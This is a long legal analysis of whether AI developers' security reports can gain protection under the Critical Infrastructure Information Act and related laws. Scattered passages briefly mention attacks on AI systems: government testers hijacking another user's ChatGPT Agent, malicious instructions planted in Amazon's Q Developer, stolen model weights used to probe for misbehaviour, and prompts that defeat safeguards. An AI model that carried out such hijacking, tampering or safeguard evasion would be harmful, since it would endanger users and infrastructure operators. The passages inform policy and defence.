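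Civil discovery has produced even less case law. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi's *Order Granting Motion to Compel*, from May 2025, arose from two landowners' suit against Atmos Energy over a gas pipeline that crossed about 7,270 feet of their farmland. The landowners asked for the pipe's depth at ten-foot intervals. Atmos objected that the answer would disclose Sensitive Security Information, PCII or both, and wanted the court to first order the landowners to keep it confidential.

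When Atmos later asked for that order, it relied on the rules on Sensitive Security Information and old Transportation Security Administration memos. The judge did not analyze the CII Act. She found the pipeline data relevant under ordinary discovery rules and gave Atmos two business days to hand it over. She also rejected the company's proposed confidentiality order, but let it try again with an affidavit on what harm disclosure would cause, whether the data was already public, and how the company kept it secret. In the meantime, the landowners could show the data only to people working on the case.

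This order shows that a company gains nothing by merely mentioning PCII in an objection. It is not a ruling against PCII protection. Nothing in it indicates that Atmos had submitted the data to the program, and the company was willing to hand the data over if the landowners kept it confidential. To test the Act's bar on civil use, a company would have to prove that it had made a submission and argue that the bar covers the document the plaintiff wants.

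### The copy a company keeps

That document will nearly always be the company's own copy. A plaintiff cannot get the government's copy through FOIA and has no need to, since discovery allows the plaintiff to ask the company directly. Whether the bar covers retained copies is therefore the most important open question about the Act for a company that fears a lawsuit. The official texts point in different directions:

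| Text | What it provides | Company's own copy |
|---|---|---|
| CII Act, bar on civil use | No third party may use submitted information "directly" in a civil action without the submitter's written consent | Not mentioned |
| CII Act, independently obtained information | Others may obtain the information in ways the Act's protections do not cover, and use it as the law allows | Possibly available through ordinary discovery |
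| Code of Federal Regulations | Direct use includes use of "any drafts or copies of PCII retained by the submitter" | Protected at trial and in discovery |
| CISA's guidance | Protection does not extend "to the copy retained by the submitter" | Not protected |

The last two can be reconciled. In its guidance, CISA also warns state, tribal and local bodies that the public may still be able to request their original records, as happened in Santa Clara, and tells submitters that they may use their own copies as they see fit. The guidance may therefore concern records laws and everyday handling, while the regulation concerns evidence in lawsuits. But CISA's sentence has no such limit. The PCII Program's *How to Submit Critical Infrastructure Information (CII) For PCII Protection* contained almost the same sentence in 2016, so the wording is not a recent slip.

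The regulation's reading is stronger, at least for an analysis that a company wrote for the program. The regulation has the force of law, unlike the guidance. The Act also bars use by "any third party", and that bar would achieve very little if it covered only the government's copy, because private plaintiffs can almost never get that copy. Finally, the California court relied on the words "provided to a State or local government", which limit the override of state disclosure laws. The bar on civil use has no similar limit.

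The best opposing argument relies on the Act's provision on independently obtained information. A plaintiff could argue that asking a company for its own files is an independent way to get them. The company would reply that the Act forbids this use in discovery, so the plaintiff has not obtained the document in a way the Act allows. Both arguments are circular, and neither the Act's wording nor the current regulation, which does not repeat the provision, settles the question.

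A judge might look instead at why the document exists. If a company wrote an analysis for the program, the copy it keeps is a duplicate of the submission. The case is different if its engineers wrote a test report for their own use and the company sent it to CISA six months later. Plaintiffs could have demanded that report if the company had never heard of the program, so Bagley's "black hole" objection is strong here. A plaintiff could also argue that the report falls outside the regulation's definition, which refers to opinions and analyses "prepared and submitted as CII". The hypothetical AI developer's test report is of this second kind, as many security reports probably are.

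A company cannot rely on the regulation even for the first kind of document, because no court is known to have applied the definition. A judge might also doubt that Homeland Security had the power to write it. Congress told the department to set procedures for the "receipt, care, and storage" of submissions by federal agencies, which is quite different from deciding what evidence courts may admit. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, federal judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The plaintiff could add that CISA, which runs the program, tells the public that retained copies are unprotected.

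Relying on the guidance is no safer for a company on the other side of a lawsuit. If a port sued the maker of its crane software and demanded the maker's internal security study, the port could cite CISA's guidance, but the maker could cite the regulation in response. CISA can also change the guidance on its web page at any time.

A company that wants the best chance of protection could write a separate analysis for the program and keep it apart from its ordinary engineering records. It should also prepare to ask for a confidentiality order, with the kind of evidence the Mississippi judge wanted from Atmos. The order could stop the plaintiff from showing the report to anyone else, though it would not keep the report out of the case.

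## Whether AI developers' security information meets the definition

The dispute over retained copies matters to an AI developer only if its report is critical infrastructure information (CII). The hardest part is connecting the report to the security of critical infrastructure or a protected system. The developer must also show that the information is not customarily public and that it is submitting the information voluntarily. There is no public ruling on an AI developer's submission, so any answer has to rest on the wording of the CII Act and its regulation.

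### Whether a frontier model is critical infrastructure

A system is critical infrastructure if it is so vital that its "incapacity or destruction" would have a debilitating effect on the country. The federal government also divides infrastructure into 16 sectors, such as energy and information technology, which help it decide which agency works with which companies, but the Act's definition does not mention them. A corner bakery is in the food sector but is not vital to the country, and a company outside all 16 sectors could still run a vital system.

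An AI developer therefore has to show what would happen if a particular model stopped working. *The Invisible Backbone*, an August 2026 report by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, collects evidence that the country depends on AI. In a 2024 survey, 64 percent of federal employees and 51 percent of state and local employees used AI applications daily or several times a week. The Food and Drug Administration uses AI to review drug applications, and the U.S. military has used it for real-time targeting in Iran.

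The survey measures how often people use AI, not what would happen without it. An official who loses access to one chatbot can switch to a competitor's or write the memo without AI. The group also cites banks and energy companies, but banks had relied on AI to detect fraud for more than a decade by 2024, and energy companies have long used machine learning to analyze grid data, so neither practice proves that they depend on a frontier developer. The military example is better evidence because officers may have no tested substitute during an operation.

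Americans for Responsible Innovation's argument about concentration is more convincing. Only a handful of companies build the large models that other businesses adapt for their own products, so one failure could affect many customers at once. This dependence is also likely to grow. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) expect AI to displace human labor gradually, which would leave fewer opportunities for people to step in when it fails. A model that is only convenient today could become vital in a few years without any change in the law.

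Weight theft does not fit this test well. "Incapacity or destruction" means that something stops working or no longer exists, but a thief who copies the weights leaves the originals in place, and the developer's customers notice nothing. The theft may still be very bad for national security because somebody else now has the model too, but that harm is a loss of confidentiality.

This problem affects only one step of the definition. The words "incapacity or destruction" determine which systems are critical infrastructure. Once a system qualifies, CII includes information about its "compromise" and about its ability to resist an intruder. If a spy copies files from a power grid's control room and breaks nothing, the grid company's report on the intrusion is still CII, because losing the control room would be debilitating. A report on weight theft could qualify in the same way if the country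 could not easily do without the model. But the developer cannot prove that its model is critical infrastructure just by describing how much China would gain from a copy.

Unreleased models, which The Cipher Brief's article emphasizes protecting most, are the hardest to fit within the definition. Nobody outside the company relies on them, so losing one would not interrupt the power supply. The developer would have a better argument if the same storage also held the weights of a model that customers rely on.

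A developer can also improve its case by describing the risk of tampering as well as theft. An intruder who can copy weights may also be able to delete or alter them. Backups should limit the damage from deletion, but alteration is harder to notice. Americans for Responsible Innovation warns that a manipulated model could go undetected if its outputs still looked correct. A test report that covers tampering addresses whether the model will keep working properly, which is much closer to the Act's idea of incapacity than theft is.

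### Models and data centers as protected systems

The developer can also make the connection without showing that its own model is vital to the nation. A protected system only has to affect the viability of a critical infrastructure facility "directly or indirectly". If an electricity company could not safely balance supply and demand without a model, the model affects the viability of the company's control center.

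Pendleton and colleagues report that AI is becoming essential to managing the energy grid, keeping transportation safe and protecting communications networks. They contrast a model failure at a bank, which might send a customer an unnecessary fraud alert, with the failure of an AI-enabled control system at a utility, which might cut off the power. A developer that wants to call its model a protected system should therefore look for customers like the utility. A hospital that uses a chatbot to draft letters would continue treating patients without it, so that use is a poor basis for calling the chatbot a protected system.

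The developer may not know which of its customers use a model this way, particularly if those customers reach it through another company's product. It could ask a utility for a short statement of how the utility uses the model and what would happen in an outage. The developer could include this statement with its submission, because the Act also protects material that explains the CII or puts it in context.

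The reach of "indirectly" is less clear. In July 2025 an attacker inserted malicious instructions into Amazon's Q Developer, a coding assistant with 964,000 installations. The instructions failed to run only because they contained a mistake. Some of those installations may well have been at companies that write software for hospitals or power plants. If that connection is enough, almost any popular programming tool is a protected system. A cautious program office would probably want the developer to identify at least one facility and explain how the harm would reach it.

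Information about data centers fits the definition more easily than information about models. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) warns that interruptions at AI data centers can put vital national functions at risk and cause failures in other critical systems. Americans for Responsible Innovation describes a more direct effect on the grid. Large data centers use so much electricity that if several disconnect unexpectedly during a disturbance, the sudden drop in demand can destabilize a region's power system. The controls that disconnect them therefore affect the viability of power facilities, even if the computers inside are only training a model that nobody uses yet.

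An AI developer's reliance on electricity, water and telecommunications does not help its information meet the definition, because it shows only that those services are important to the data center. A data center's status as critical infrastructure also does not automatically extend to everything stored there. For example, a report on the security of the center's power controls does not cover who can copy the model weights.

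For weight-security information, the developer still has to explain why unauthorized copying matters to the facility. One plausible reason is that someone with a copy of a model can privately test ways to make it misbehave, then try the successful ones on the utility that uses it. Weight theft could therefore be a step toward an attack on the utility as well as a loss to the developer.

### The campaign to make AI a sector

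Officially naming AI as a critical infrastructure sector would make these arguments easier to make. In a report, Americans for Responsible Innovation called on the President to do so in a national security memorandum. Its proposed sector includes model developers and their weights, data centers, chip manufacturers, and the platforms that deliver AI to customers. The government would choose a lead agency, identify the most important companies, and share intelligence with the industry where the law allows. Jessica Maksimov, who co-wrote the report, told CyberScoop that CISA was the best choice to lead because it already manages eight sectors and is used to problems that cross industries. CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* says that designation gives companies access to federal services, often free, such as help after an attack and current threat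 intelligence.

The group applied a test that CISA proposed in 2021 for deciding what should be a sector. The members must provide common functions, disrupting them must be debilitating, existing rules must fail to manage the risks, and the sector must benefit from government coordination. Only the requirement of debilitating disruption resembles the CII Act's definition. The government could therefore reject an AI sector for reasons unrelated to whether a developer's system is vital.

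In 2024 the Biden administration decided against creating critical infrastructure sectors for space systems and the bioeconomy. Officials said that space was already part of many sectors and that the bioeconomy's risks were not unique enough. Americans for Responsible Innovation replies that AI has no comparable regulator and faces unusual threats, including weight theft and the poisoning of training data. This is a good answer on the bioeconomy but less convincing on space, because the group's main argument is that AI has become part of almost every other sector, which is close to the reason officials gave for leaving space out.

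The Trump administration has not accepted the proposal. Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, told a conference in Maryland that AI is "generated and derived from things that critical infrastructure support and provide". According to GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure*, he thought the data centers and communications that make AI work "are probably critical". He also said CISA was moving from broad sectors toward the particular assets adversaries are most likely to attack.

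Andersen was explaining policy, not interpreting the CII Act, but the program office is part of his agency and may well take the same view. That view would help a developer submitting a report on its data center and hurt one submitting a report on its weights. His emphasis on particular assets is also closer to the Act, because the Act's test is whether a system is vital, not whether its owner belongs to an important industry.

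Other objections concern the sector system itself. Matt Hayden, a former Homeland Security official, expects the government to cover frontier models eventually, but told CyberScoop that agencies would fight over who should lead. The Commerce and Treasury departments have had more prominent roles in the administration's AI policy. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reported in November that CISA was missing from the task force, and that experts thought the group might have trouble working with infrastructure operators without CISA. Bob Kolasky, a former CISA official who co-wrote *Load-Bearing*, warned that the existing sectors vary greatly in how they function, so adding another would not guarantee much coordination.

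Mercatus Center's *Critical Risks* objects more broadly that federal infrastructure policy has such unclear boundaries that the government can classify almost anything as critical. It was criticizing the use of this policy to regulate AI. For PCII, unclear boundaries would make it easier to submit information but harder to defend its secrecy if a judge asked what made the system vital.

Boguslaw (2026), in *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters*, reports a fear that designation would help AI companies and federal law enforcement exchange information about the industry's critics. He relies partly on unnamed sources for the claim that this would be its main effect. The fear does have some basis in the PCII rules, because CII includes threats of physical attack. A developer could submit a report naming people it suspected of planning to damage a data center, and those people could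 not obtain the report under FOIA. A report about lawful criticism should not qualify, but outsiders would struggle to check. Power companies can already submit reports on suspected attackers, and designation would make it easier for AI companies to do the same.

Industry groups were still campaigning for designation when Boguslaw's article appeared on November 20, 2026, and there is no public sign that the President has agreed since. CISA may have a quicker option in ANCHOR-CI, a program Homeland Security introduced in July to bring companies and officials together on new cyber threats. According to CyberScoop, the program also lets CISA's director add individual companies to existing sectors. Kolasky told the outlet that he expects the government to designate companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic eventually.

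### What designation would change for PCII

A presidential designation would be strong evidence that at least some AI systems are vital, and the program office would then find it difficult to tell a leading developer that its main model was unrelated to critical infrastructure. The office could also create a categorical inclusion for weight-security assessments. A decision by CISA's director to add one developer to the information technology sector would probably influence the office about as much as a presidential designation, at least for that company.

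But the President cannot change the Act's definition in a memorandum. A court could still ask whether a particular system was vital or affected a facility that was. A small company that sells an AI tool for writing birthday cards would belong to the new sector without running anything critical. Even OpenAI or Anthropic would have to submit non-public information voluntarily, with an express statement, and would have the same doubts about the copies it kept.

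Designation could strengthen a developer's claim that its system is critical infrastructure, but it could also make reports of the developer's most serious incidents harder to protect as PCII. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants designation to bring AI companies under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), which will require many companies to report attacks to CISA. Those mandatory reports would not be voluntary submissions, as PCII protection requires.

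### Information that is not customarily public

Most information about the security of model weights easily meets the secrecy requirement. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, information "regarding system, facility, or operational security" is not in the public domain. A developer's unpublished tests, access lists and records of past intrusions fit this description.

It makes more sense to read the sentence as a presumption about the kind of information companies normally keep private than to read it literally. A literal reading would also cover security information that a company has posted on its own website, but the Act requires that information not be customarily public, and the submitter has to certify this.

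California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased model weights. They may redact details to protect their cybersecurity. The published framework would not qualify as CII because it is public, but the redacted details could. A developer that submits an unredacted version should mark the passages it has already published. The program does not require this, but marking them makes the developer's certification more credible.

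After a leak, the *Financial Times* reported roughly how outside reviewers had rated OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies did not regularly publish those reviews, so the reviews themselves could still meet the requirement that information be "not customarily in the public domain."

If a developer releases a model's weights for anyone to download, the weights are public, but other information about the model may not be. For example, if a water company runs an open model and the developer discovers an input that makes the model issue dangerous instructions, an unpublished report on the flaw could still be CII because few people know about it.

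A developer should not submit the weights of a closed model either, even though they are secret. The Act protects information related to the security of a system. The weights are part of the system, and CISA does not need them to understand how the developer guards them. Sending them would also create another copy for a spy to steal.

### Reporting laws and voluntary submissions

State laws increasingly require AI developers to report incidents, but developers can still submit the same information to CISA voluntarily. A submission is involuntary only if Homeland Security uses its own legal power to compel the information. SB 53 requires incident reports within 15 days, and New York's RAISE Act will require them within 72 hours from January 1, 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A developer that must report an intrusion to California can also choose to report it to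 CISA, and CISA's copy can become PCII.

California's copy of an incident report would not have PCII protection, because the state would have received it from the developer and not through the PCII program. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public-records law, which would give the developer some protection, but that exemption is separate from the federal bars on civil and regulatory use.

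A PCII submission does not satisfy either state's requirements or other reporting duties, and the developer cannot use the program to avoid publishing a safety framework.

CIRCIA is a greater complication because Homeland Security's CISA will enforce it. Poireault (2026), in *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for Sweeping New Cyber Reporting Rules*, explains that companies will have to report qualifying incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. CISA's 2024 proposal covers any organization in the 16 critical infrastructure sectors that is too large to count as a small business, plus others, such as hospitals, regardless of size. One security executive estimated the total at about 316,000 organizations. A large AI developer might be covered as part of the information technology sector without any new designation.

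These duties have not started. CISA missed a legal deadline in October 2025 and later targets in 2026, and sent its final rule to the White House on October 1. The rule was still awaiting approval on November 10, when only federal civilian agencies had to report incidents to CISA (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). For now, a developer that tells CISA about an intrusion does so voluntarily and can ask for PCII protection.

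Once the rule applies, a required report would no longer meet the definition. CIRCIA covers incidents that cause a substantial loss of confidentiality, so the theft of a model's weights could be reportable even if the model kept working. The developer would instead have CIRCIA's protections, which Poireault reports will exempt reports from FOIA and bar their use as evidence in enforcement actions. The same executive warned that these protections would not cover the underlying incident or an answer that CISA obtained by subpoena.

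Companies will still have plenty of security information to submit voluntarily under CIRCIA. A developer that finds a security gap in its storage, with no sign that anyone has exploited it, has no incident to report. After a theft, it could send the required report and separately submit an analysis of weaknesses that CISA had not asked about. Keeping the two documents separate would be wise, because the program office might doubt that a document containing required answers was voluntary. PCII that the developer had submitted before the rule took effect would keep its protection.

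A submission can be voluntary even if the company wants something in return, so the hypothetical developer could submit its test report hoping the government would tell it whether foreign spies knew about the gap. The submission should also count as voluntary if the developer wants federal experts to test its defenses.

### Which information is most likely to qualify

The type of information matters more than the importance of the company that submits it. This ranking assumes that AI is not a designated sector and that the developer follows the program's procedures:

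| Information | Chance of qualifying | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Unpublished flaw in software that controls a power plant, water system or hospital equipment | High | The software affects a particular facility |
| Security test of the controls that connect a large data center to the grid | High | A sudden disconnection could affect power facilities |
| Weight-security test for a model that a utility needs for its operations | Fair | Whether the utility could manage without the model |
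| Weight-security test for a popular model with no identified infrastructure customer | Uncertain | Whether the model is itself vital to the country |
| Weight-security test for an unreleased model | Low | Nobody outside the company depends on it |
| General test of a model's dangerous abilities | Low | The test is not about the security of a particular system |
| Incident report required under CIRCIA's final rule | Very low | Homeland Security compels it |
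| Published safety framework or open weights | Very low | The information is already public |

Software flaws come first because the developer does not have to argue that AI is infrastructure. But a large collection of flaws may not qualify as a whole. Anthropic has said its Mythos model found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, and some flaws in a collection that size might be in programs with no role in any critical facility. A flaw in a widely used operating system has at least an indirect link to many facilities, while a flaw in a video game probably has none. The developer would do better to group the flaws by the facilities they affect than to send the whole list with one general explanation.

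Tests of dangerous abilities are harder to classify than the table suggests. A score showing that a model has become better at hacking describes the model but provides little information about the security of any particular system. If the test showed that the model could break into a specific type of controller used in water plants, the result would also describe a weakness in those plants. The developer could submit that finding as CII and leave out the general score.

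## Where AI developers now send security information

If an AI developer finds an unpublished flaw in power-plant software, its information about the flaw is probably critical infrastructure information (CII). That information becomes Protected CII (PCII) only if the developer sends it to the PCII Program Office or a designee, with an express statement that it expects protection from disclosure. In 2025 and 2026, developers told the government about security problems through several other offices, and the main public documents on these channels do not mention the PCII program. A developer that uses one of these channels has to find out whether anything else protects its information.

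### CISA's playbook for AI companies

In January 2025 CISA published the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, a guide to voluntarily sharing information about AI security. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other companies helped write it, and it drew on two exercises in 2024 in which officials and companies practiced responding to AI security incidents. Companies send this information to CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, through which the agency and companies plan defenses together. The playbook includes checklists of what to report about an incident or a vulnerability.

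The hypothetical developer could easily describe the gap in its storage this way. But the playbook's section on legal protections relies on the 2015 information-sharing act and never mentions PCII, even though CISA runs the PCII program. A developer that followed the playbook exactly would not produce PCII, because nothing would prompt it to attach an express statement or look for a designee. It might label its report under the Traffic Light Protocol, which uses colors to show how widely recipients may share information. A red label means recipients should keep the information to themselves, but it is not an express statement and has no effect on a lawsuit.

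PCII may have been left out because its training and need-to-know rules would slow down the warnings that the collaborative tries to get quickly to companies and foreign partners. Still, a short reference to the program would have helped a company that wanted to send a full security review, because the 2015 act is poorly suited to one.

### What the 2015 information-sharing act covers

The act's term "cyber threat indicator" includes a security vulnerability, a method of exploiting one, and a description of what an attacker stole. A "defensive measure" is a technique or device that detects, prevents or reduces a threat to a computer system. If the developer reports that an ordinary engineer's login gave access to its model weights, and explains how it fixed the problem, the act probably protects both statements.

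CNAS (2026), a Washington research group, points out that the act's protection against lawsuits is strongest for information that companies share through designated Homeland Security channels. This protection concerns suits over the act of sharing. If thieves take the weights and customers sue over the developer's poor security, it does not give the developer a defense. The two laws compare as follows:

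| | 2015 information-sharing act | CII Act |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Cyber threat indicators and defensive measures | Non-public information about the security of critical infrastructure or protected systems |
| Who may receive it | Federal agencies, state and local governments, and other companies | PCII Program Office or a designee |
| Express statement | Not needed | Needed |
| FOIA | Exempt | Exempt |
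| Civil lawsuits | Limits suits over the sharing itself | Bars direct use of the submission without written consent |
| Regulators | May not use it to regulate the company's lawful activities, but may use it to inform rules on computer security | No collateral regulatory use without written consent |
| Expiry | December 11, 2026, unless Congress renews it | None |

The 2015 act covers indicators and defensive measures, and an indicator includes only information "necessary to describe or identify" a threat or vulnerability. The developer's test report would also contain an overall rating of its defenses, its methods of vetting staff, and the layout of the building where it keeps its servers. Much of this is neither an indicator nor a defensive measure. The CII Act's definition expressly covers security tests and risk audits, so it suits the whole report better, but the developer must be able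 to connect its storage to critical infrastructure, which the 2015 act does not require.

*The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015*, from the Congressional Research Service, explains that companies must also remove personal information before sharing. The statute limits this duty to information that does not directly relate to a threat, but a company would probably still have to remove the names from a list of every engineer who can access the model weights. Those names would be useful to an official looking for a spy inside the company.

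The same overview describes the program that carries out the act, Automated Indicator Sharing, through which computers exchange items such as the address of a malicious website. It works well for short technical facts that defenders can feed directly into their equipment. A company can also report by hand and still have the act's protection, but a forty-page assessment submitted that way is still not an indicator.

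The act also does not specifically address AI. GAO consulted experts for *AI and Cybersecurity*, published in November 2026. According to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026), the experts said that uncertainty about liability was a key reason companies were reluctant to share information about AI tools, and that the act's age made AI-specific threats difficult to report. This difficulty is smaller for weight theft, which is an ordinary intrusion into a computer system, than for a prompt that makes a model give instructions for a weapon. Such a prompt defeats a safeguard without anyone breaking into a computer or stealing a file, so it may not be the kind of threat the act describes.

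### A law that keeps expiring

As of December 5, 2026, the 2015 act is in force for six more days. Congress originally gave it ten years. Bureaucracy Times, citing CISA's guidance, reports that its protections lapsed from October 1 to November 12, 2025, and from January 31 to February 3, 2026. The law that ended the second lapse renewed the act retroactively to its first expiry, according to Wiley Connect's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*. The retroactive renewal may help a company that shared information during a lapse, but its lawyers could not have counted on it at the time.

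The February law extended the act until September 30, and a temporary funding bill then extended it to December 11 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). If the act expires, information that companies shared while it was in force stays protected, but information they send afterward is at risk.

A longer renewal depends on negotiations over the annual defense bill, and only the House version would extend the act by ten years. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reports that 35 business groups asked for the House text, and that senior cyber officials in the Trump administration also want a straightforward extension. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, will support a long extension only with new limits on CISA, which he says has threatened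 free speech.

It is not clear how much harm the lapses did. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, an industry group that shares threat data, said he had not seen much change without a long-term extension. The business groups argue that fast sharing depends on legal certainty. Daniel's observation is better evidence about the past because he can see the sharing, while the groups were lobbying for a bill. But companies may have kept sharing because they expected Congress to renew the act each time, and that expectation could weaken.

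The CII Act has no expiry date, so a developer deciding in early December where to send a long report can at least be sure that the program's legal basis won't expire before an official reads it.

### Model testing at the Commerce Department

Some developers also let the government test their models. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements giving what is now the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation access to major new models before and after release. The department's announcement did not set out confidentiality terms, and the agreements do not appear to be public. They may well contain strict promises of secrecy. Such a promise would support a claim under exemption 4, but a contract cannot create PCII or stop a third party from seeking the developer's records in a lawsuit.

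The tests can produce very sensitive results. In 2025 the center's researchers combined flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent with a known hijacking technique and could take over another user's agent about half the time, CyberScoop reported. If OpenAI had found these flaws itself and written a report, it could have asked the PCII Program Office to protect it, but it would have needed to identify infrastructure that the flaws put at risk.

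The center's own findings are harder to protect. As a federal body, the center could not submit its researchers' notes to the PCII program. Exemption 4 could protect the parts of the notes that would reveal what OpenAI supplied, but it less clearly covers the researchers' own discoveries, because those did not come from outside the government. A developer might therefore get less protection for a flaw found by government testers than for the same flaw found by its own staff.

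CyberScoop also reported that between May and August 2025 OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, unreleased prototypes of safeguards, models without any guardrails and access to internal monitoring models. The CII Act does not bind British officials, so the company had to rely on its arrangements with the institute and on British law for protection.

### The June 2026 executive order

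On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). CRS's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes it as the latest in a series on AI and cybersecurity. The order created two more channels for AI developers to send security information.

The order gave the Treasury 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with AI companies and infrastructure operators, in consultation with the National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and the National Cyber Director. The clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate searches for software flaws so that groups do not duplicate or disrupt one another's work. It also checks the flaws and helps decide which to fix first. These services are close to what a developer needs if its model finds a thousand flaws in other companies' programs.

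The order sets no confidentiality terms for the clearinghouse. CISA's role as an adviser does not make Treasury officials designees, so a flaw that a developer reports only to the clearinghouse is not PCII. While the 2015 act is in force, it should protect a description of the flaw. If the act lapses, the developer would depend mainly on exemption 4 and any promises the clearinghouse has made to it.

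The second channel is a review of the models themselves. The order told agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. The NSA's director uses this process to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, a developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order is more specific about secrecy here, making this access subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure.

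Those requirements could protect a developer well in practice, but the order leaves their wording to the agencies. It also creates no rights enforceable against the government in court. If an official revealed a developer's secrets, the developer would need a remedy from a signed agreement or another law. The developer could not sue under the CII Act either, but that law at least carries a criminal penalty.

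Classification protects only some of this information. If the government classifies its assessment of a model, it can withhold the assessment from FOIA requesters under exemption 1. But taking part in the review does not make the company's existing security reports classified, and a plaintiff could still ask the company for them. Most of the review's results, like those of other general tests of dangerous abilities, would probably not be CII anyway.

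The trusted partners may have a stronger claim to PCII protection than the developer. The order lets developers and the government choose partners for early access, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. It also directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to AI tools. A utility that uses a covered model to find a flaw in its own control room can submit information about it to the PCII Program Office without having to argue that AI is infrastructure.

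A private contract could prevent a PCII submission. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected organizations a model with strong hacking abilities so that they could secure their software, but nondisclosure agreements stopped them from sharing important vulnerabilities they found. In May 2026, after Representative Josh Gottheimer complained, Anthropic added exceptions for responsible sharing, according to his office's *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns* (2026). A participant in a similar program should check that its contract allows a PCII submission before preparing one.

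### The cryptography reports of 2026

The most important known disclosure by AI developers to the government concerned encryption. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each company's researchers, while testing unreleased models, had independently discovered flaws in certain cryptographic methods that internet security depends on. The flaws lie in the mathematics behind these methods, and the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers do not share them. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

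The companies said in their statement that they had "promptly reported" the weaknesses to the U.S. government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They did not name the office that received the reports or any law that protected them. The NSA is the most likely recipient, or at least an early reader. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that on December 2 the NSA urged a faster change to the new standards and cited private disclosures from AI companies. CISA joined the NSA and the White House cyber office in a separate statement the same day, so it presumably knew about the weaknesses too. The reports do not become PCII just because these agencies knew about the weaknesses. The companies might also have filed the reports with the PCII Program Office, but their statement does not suggest that they did.

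The reports could plausibly have qualified for protection under the program. They were unpublished, and power companies and banks protect their systems with the same cryptography as everyone else. The program office might have questioned whether a mathematical result counts as information about a particular system's security, but the companies could have answered by naming systems that used the affected methods. Anthropic's separate papers on lattice cryptography, a different branch of the mathematics, could not have qualified because the company had published them.

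Still, the companies had little need for PCII to keep their reports from being released under FOIA. Officials can classify information about cryptology and about weaknesses in systems important to national security. The NSA also has its own exemption 3 statute, a 1959 law that lets it withhold information about its activities. Classification and the 1959 law together probably protect a report in the NSA's files from FOIA at least as well as the CII Act would. The companies also faced no obvious risk of a lawsuit, since they had not caused the faults they found, which were in methods that the whole internet uses.

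PCII status might have mattered more for how the government could use the reports. The NSA both collects foreign intelligence and defends American systems, and a weakness in common encryption is useful for both. The CII Act's limits on how federal employees use PCII do not apply to an ordinary report to the NSA. Even if a report had PCII status, the agency's mathematicians could still find the same weakness themselves and use it.

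The companies restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods or the exact dates of their discoveries. Caputo and colleagues reported that Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton linked the companies' cooperation to commitments in a "White House Accord". Such a commitment may encourage a company to report, but it does not give the report PCII status.

### An information-sharing center for AI

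Developers also exchange security information with one another. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported in April 2026 that the three companies were using the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit, to detect attempts to copy their models through distillation. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives companies antitrust protection when they share threat information, but its definition of a cybersecurity threat excludes actions that only violate consumer terms of service. Sharing data on hacked accounts would therefore fit the act much better than sharing data on customers who only sent more queries than the terms allow.

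The Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan called for a broader body, an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, to share information about threats to AI security across the critical infrastructure sectors. The Department of Homeland Security would lead it in collaboration with the Commerce Department's testing center and the National Cyber Director's office.

The CII Act could make such a center useful to developers, because it expressly allows an information-sharing organization to submit CII on behalf of its members. If three developers discovered the same weakness in software they all use to manage their data centers, the center could combine their reports into one submission, and the regulation would protect the identities of the center and its members. A developer might prefer this to contacting the program office alone, especially if the center's staff knew how to write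 the submission and explain its connection to infrastructure.

Whether the planned center could submit information to the program depends on who runs it. Most existing centers of this type are private organizations, which can make submissions. If "led by Homeland Security" means that the AI center will be a federal office, it could not, because federal bodies are ineligible. Developers would then be sending information directly to the department, but it would become PCII only if the people receiving it were designees. The founders could avoid the problem by setting up a private center with federal advisers, or by having Homeland Security appoint designees on the center's staff.

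Members would also need to be careful about what they told one another before the center made a submission. PCII protection covers the copy sent to the program office but not a competitor's notes from a members' meeting, so the center would need its own confidentiality rules for those notes. Members would still rely on the 2015 act for protection against antitrust claims.

The Frontier Model Forum might already be able to submit information on its members' behalf. The CII Act's definition of an information-sharing organization includes informal collaborations whose purposes include gathering, analyzing or sharing CII. The forum would have to show that its security work meets that description. Its reports on distillation would be a poor first submission, since copying a model's answers does not usually threaten infrastructure.

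### Connecting these channels to the program

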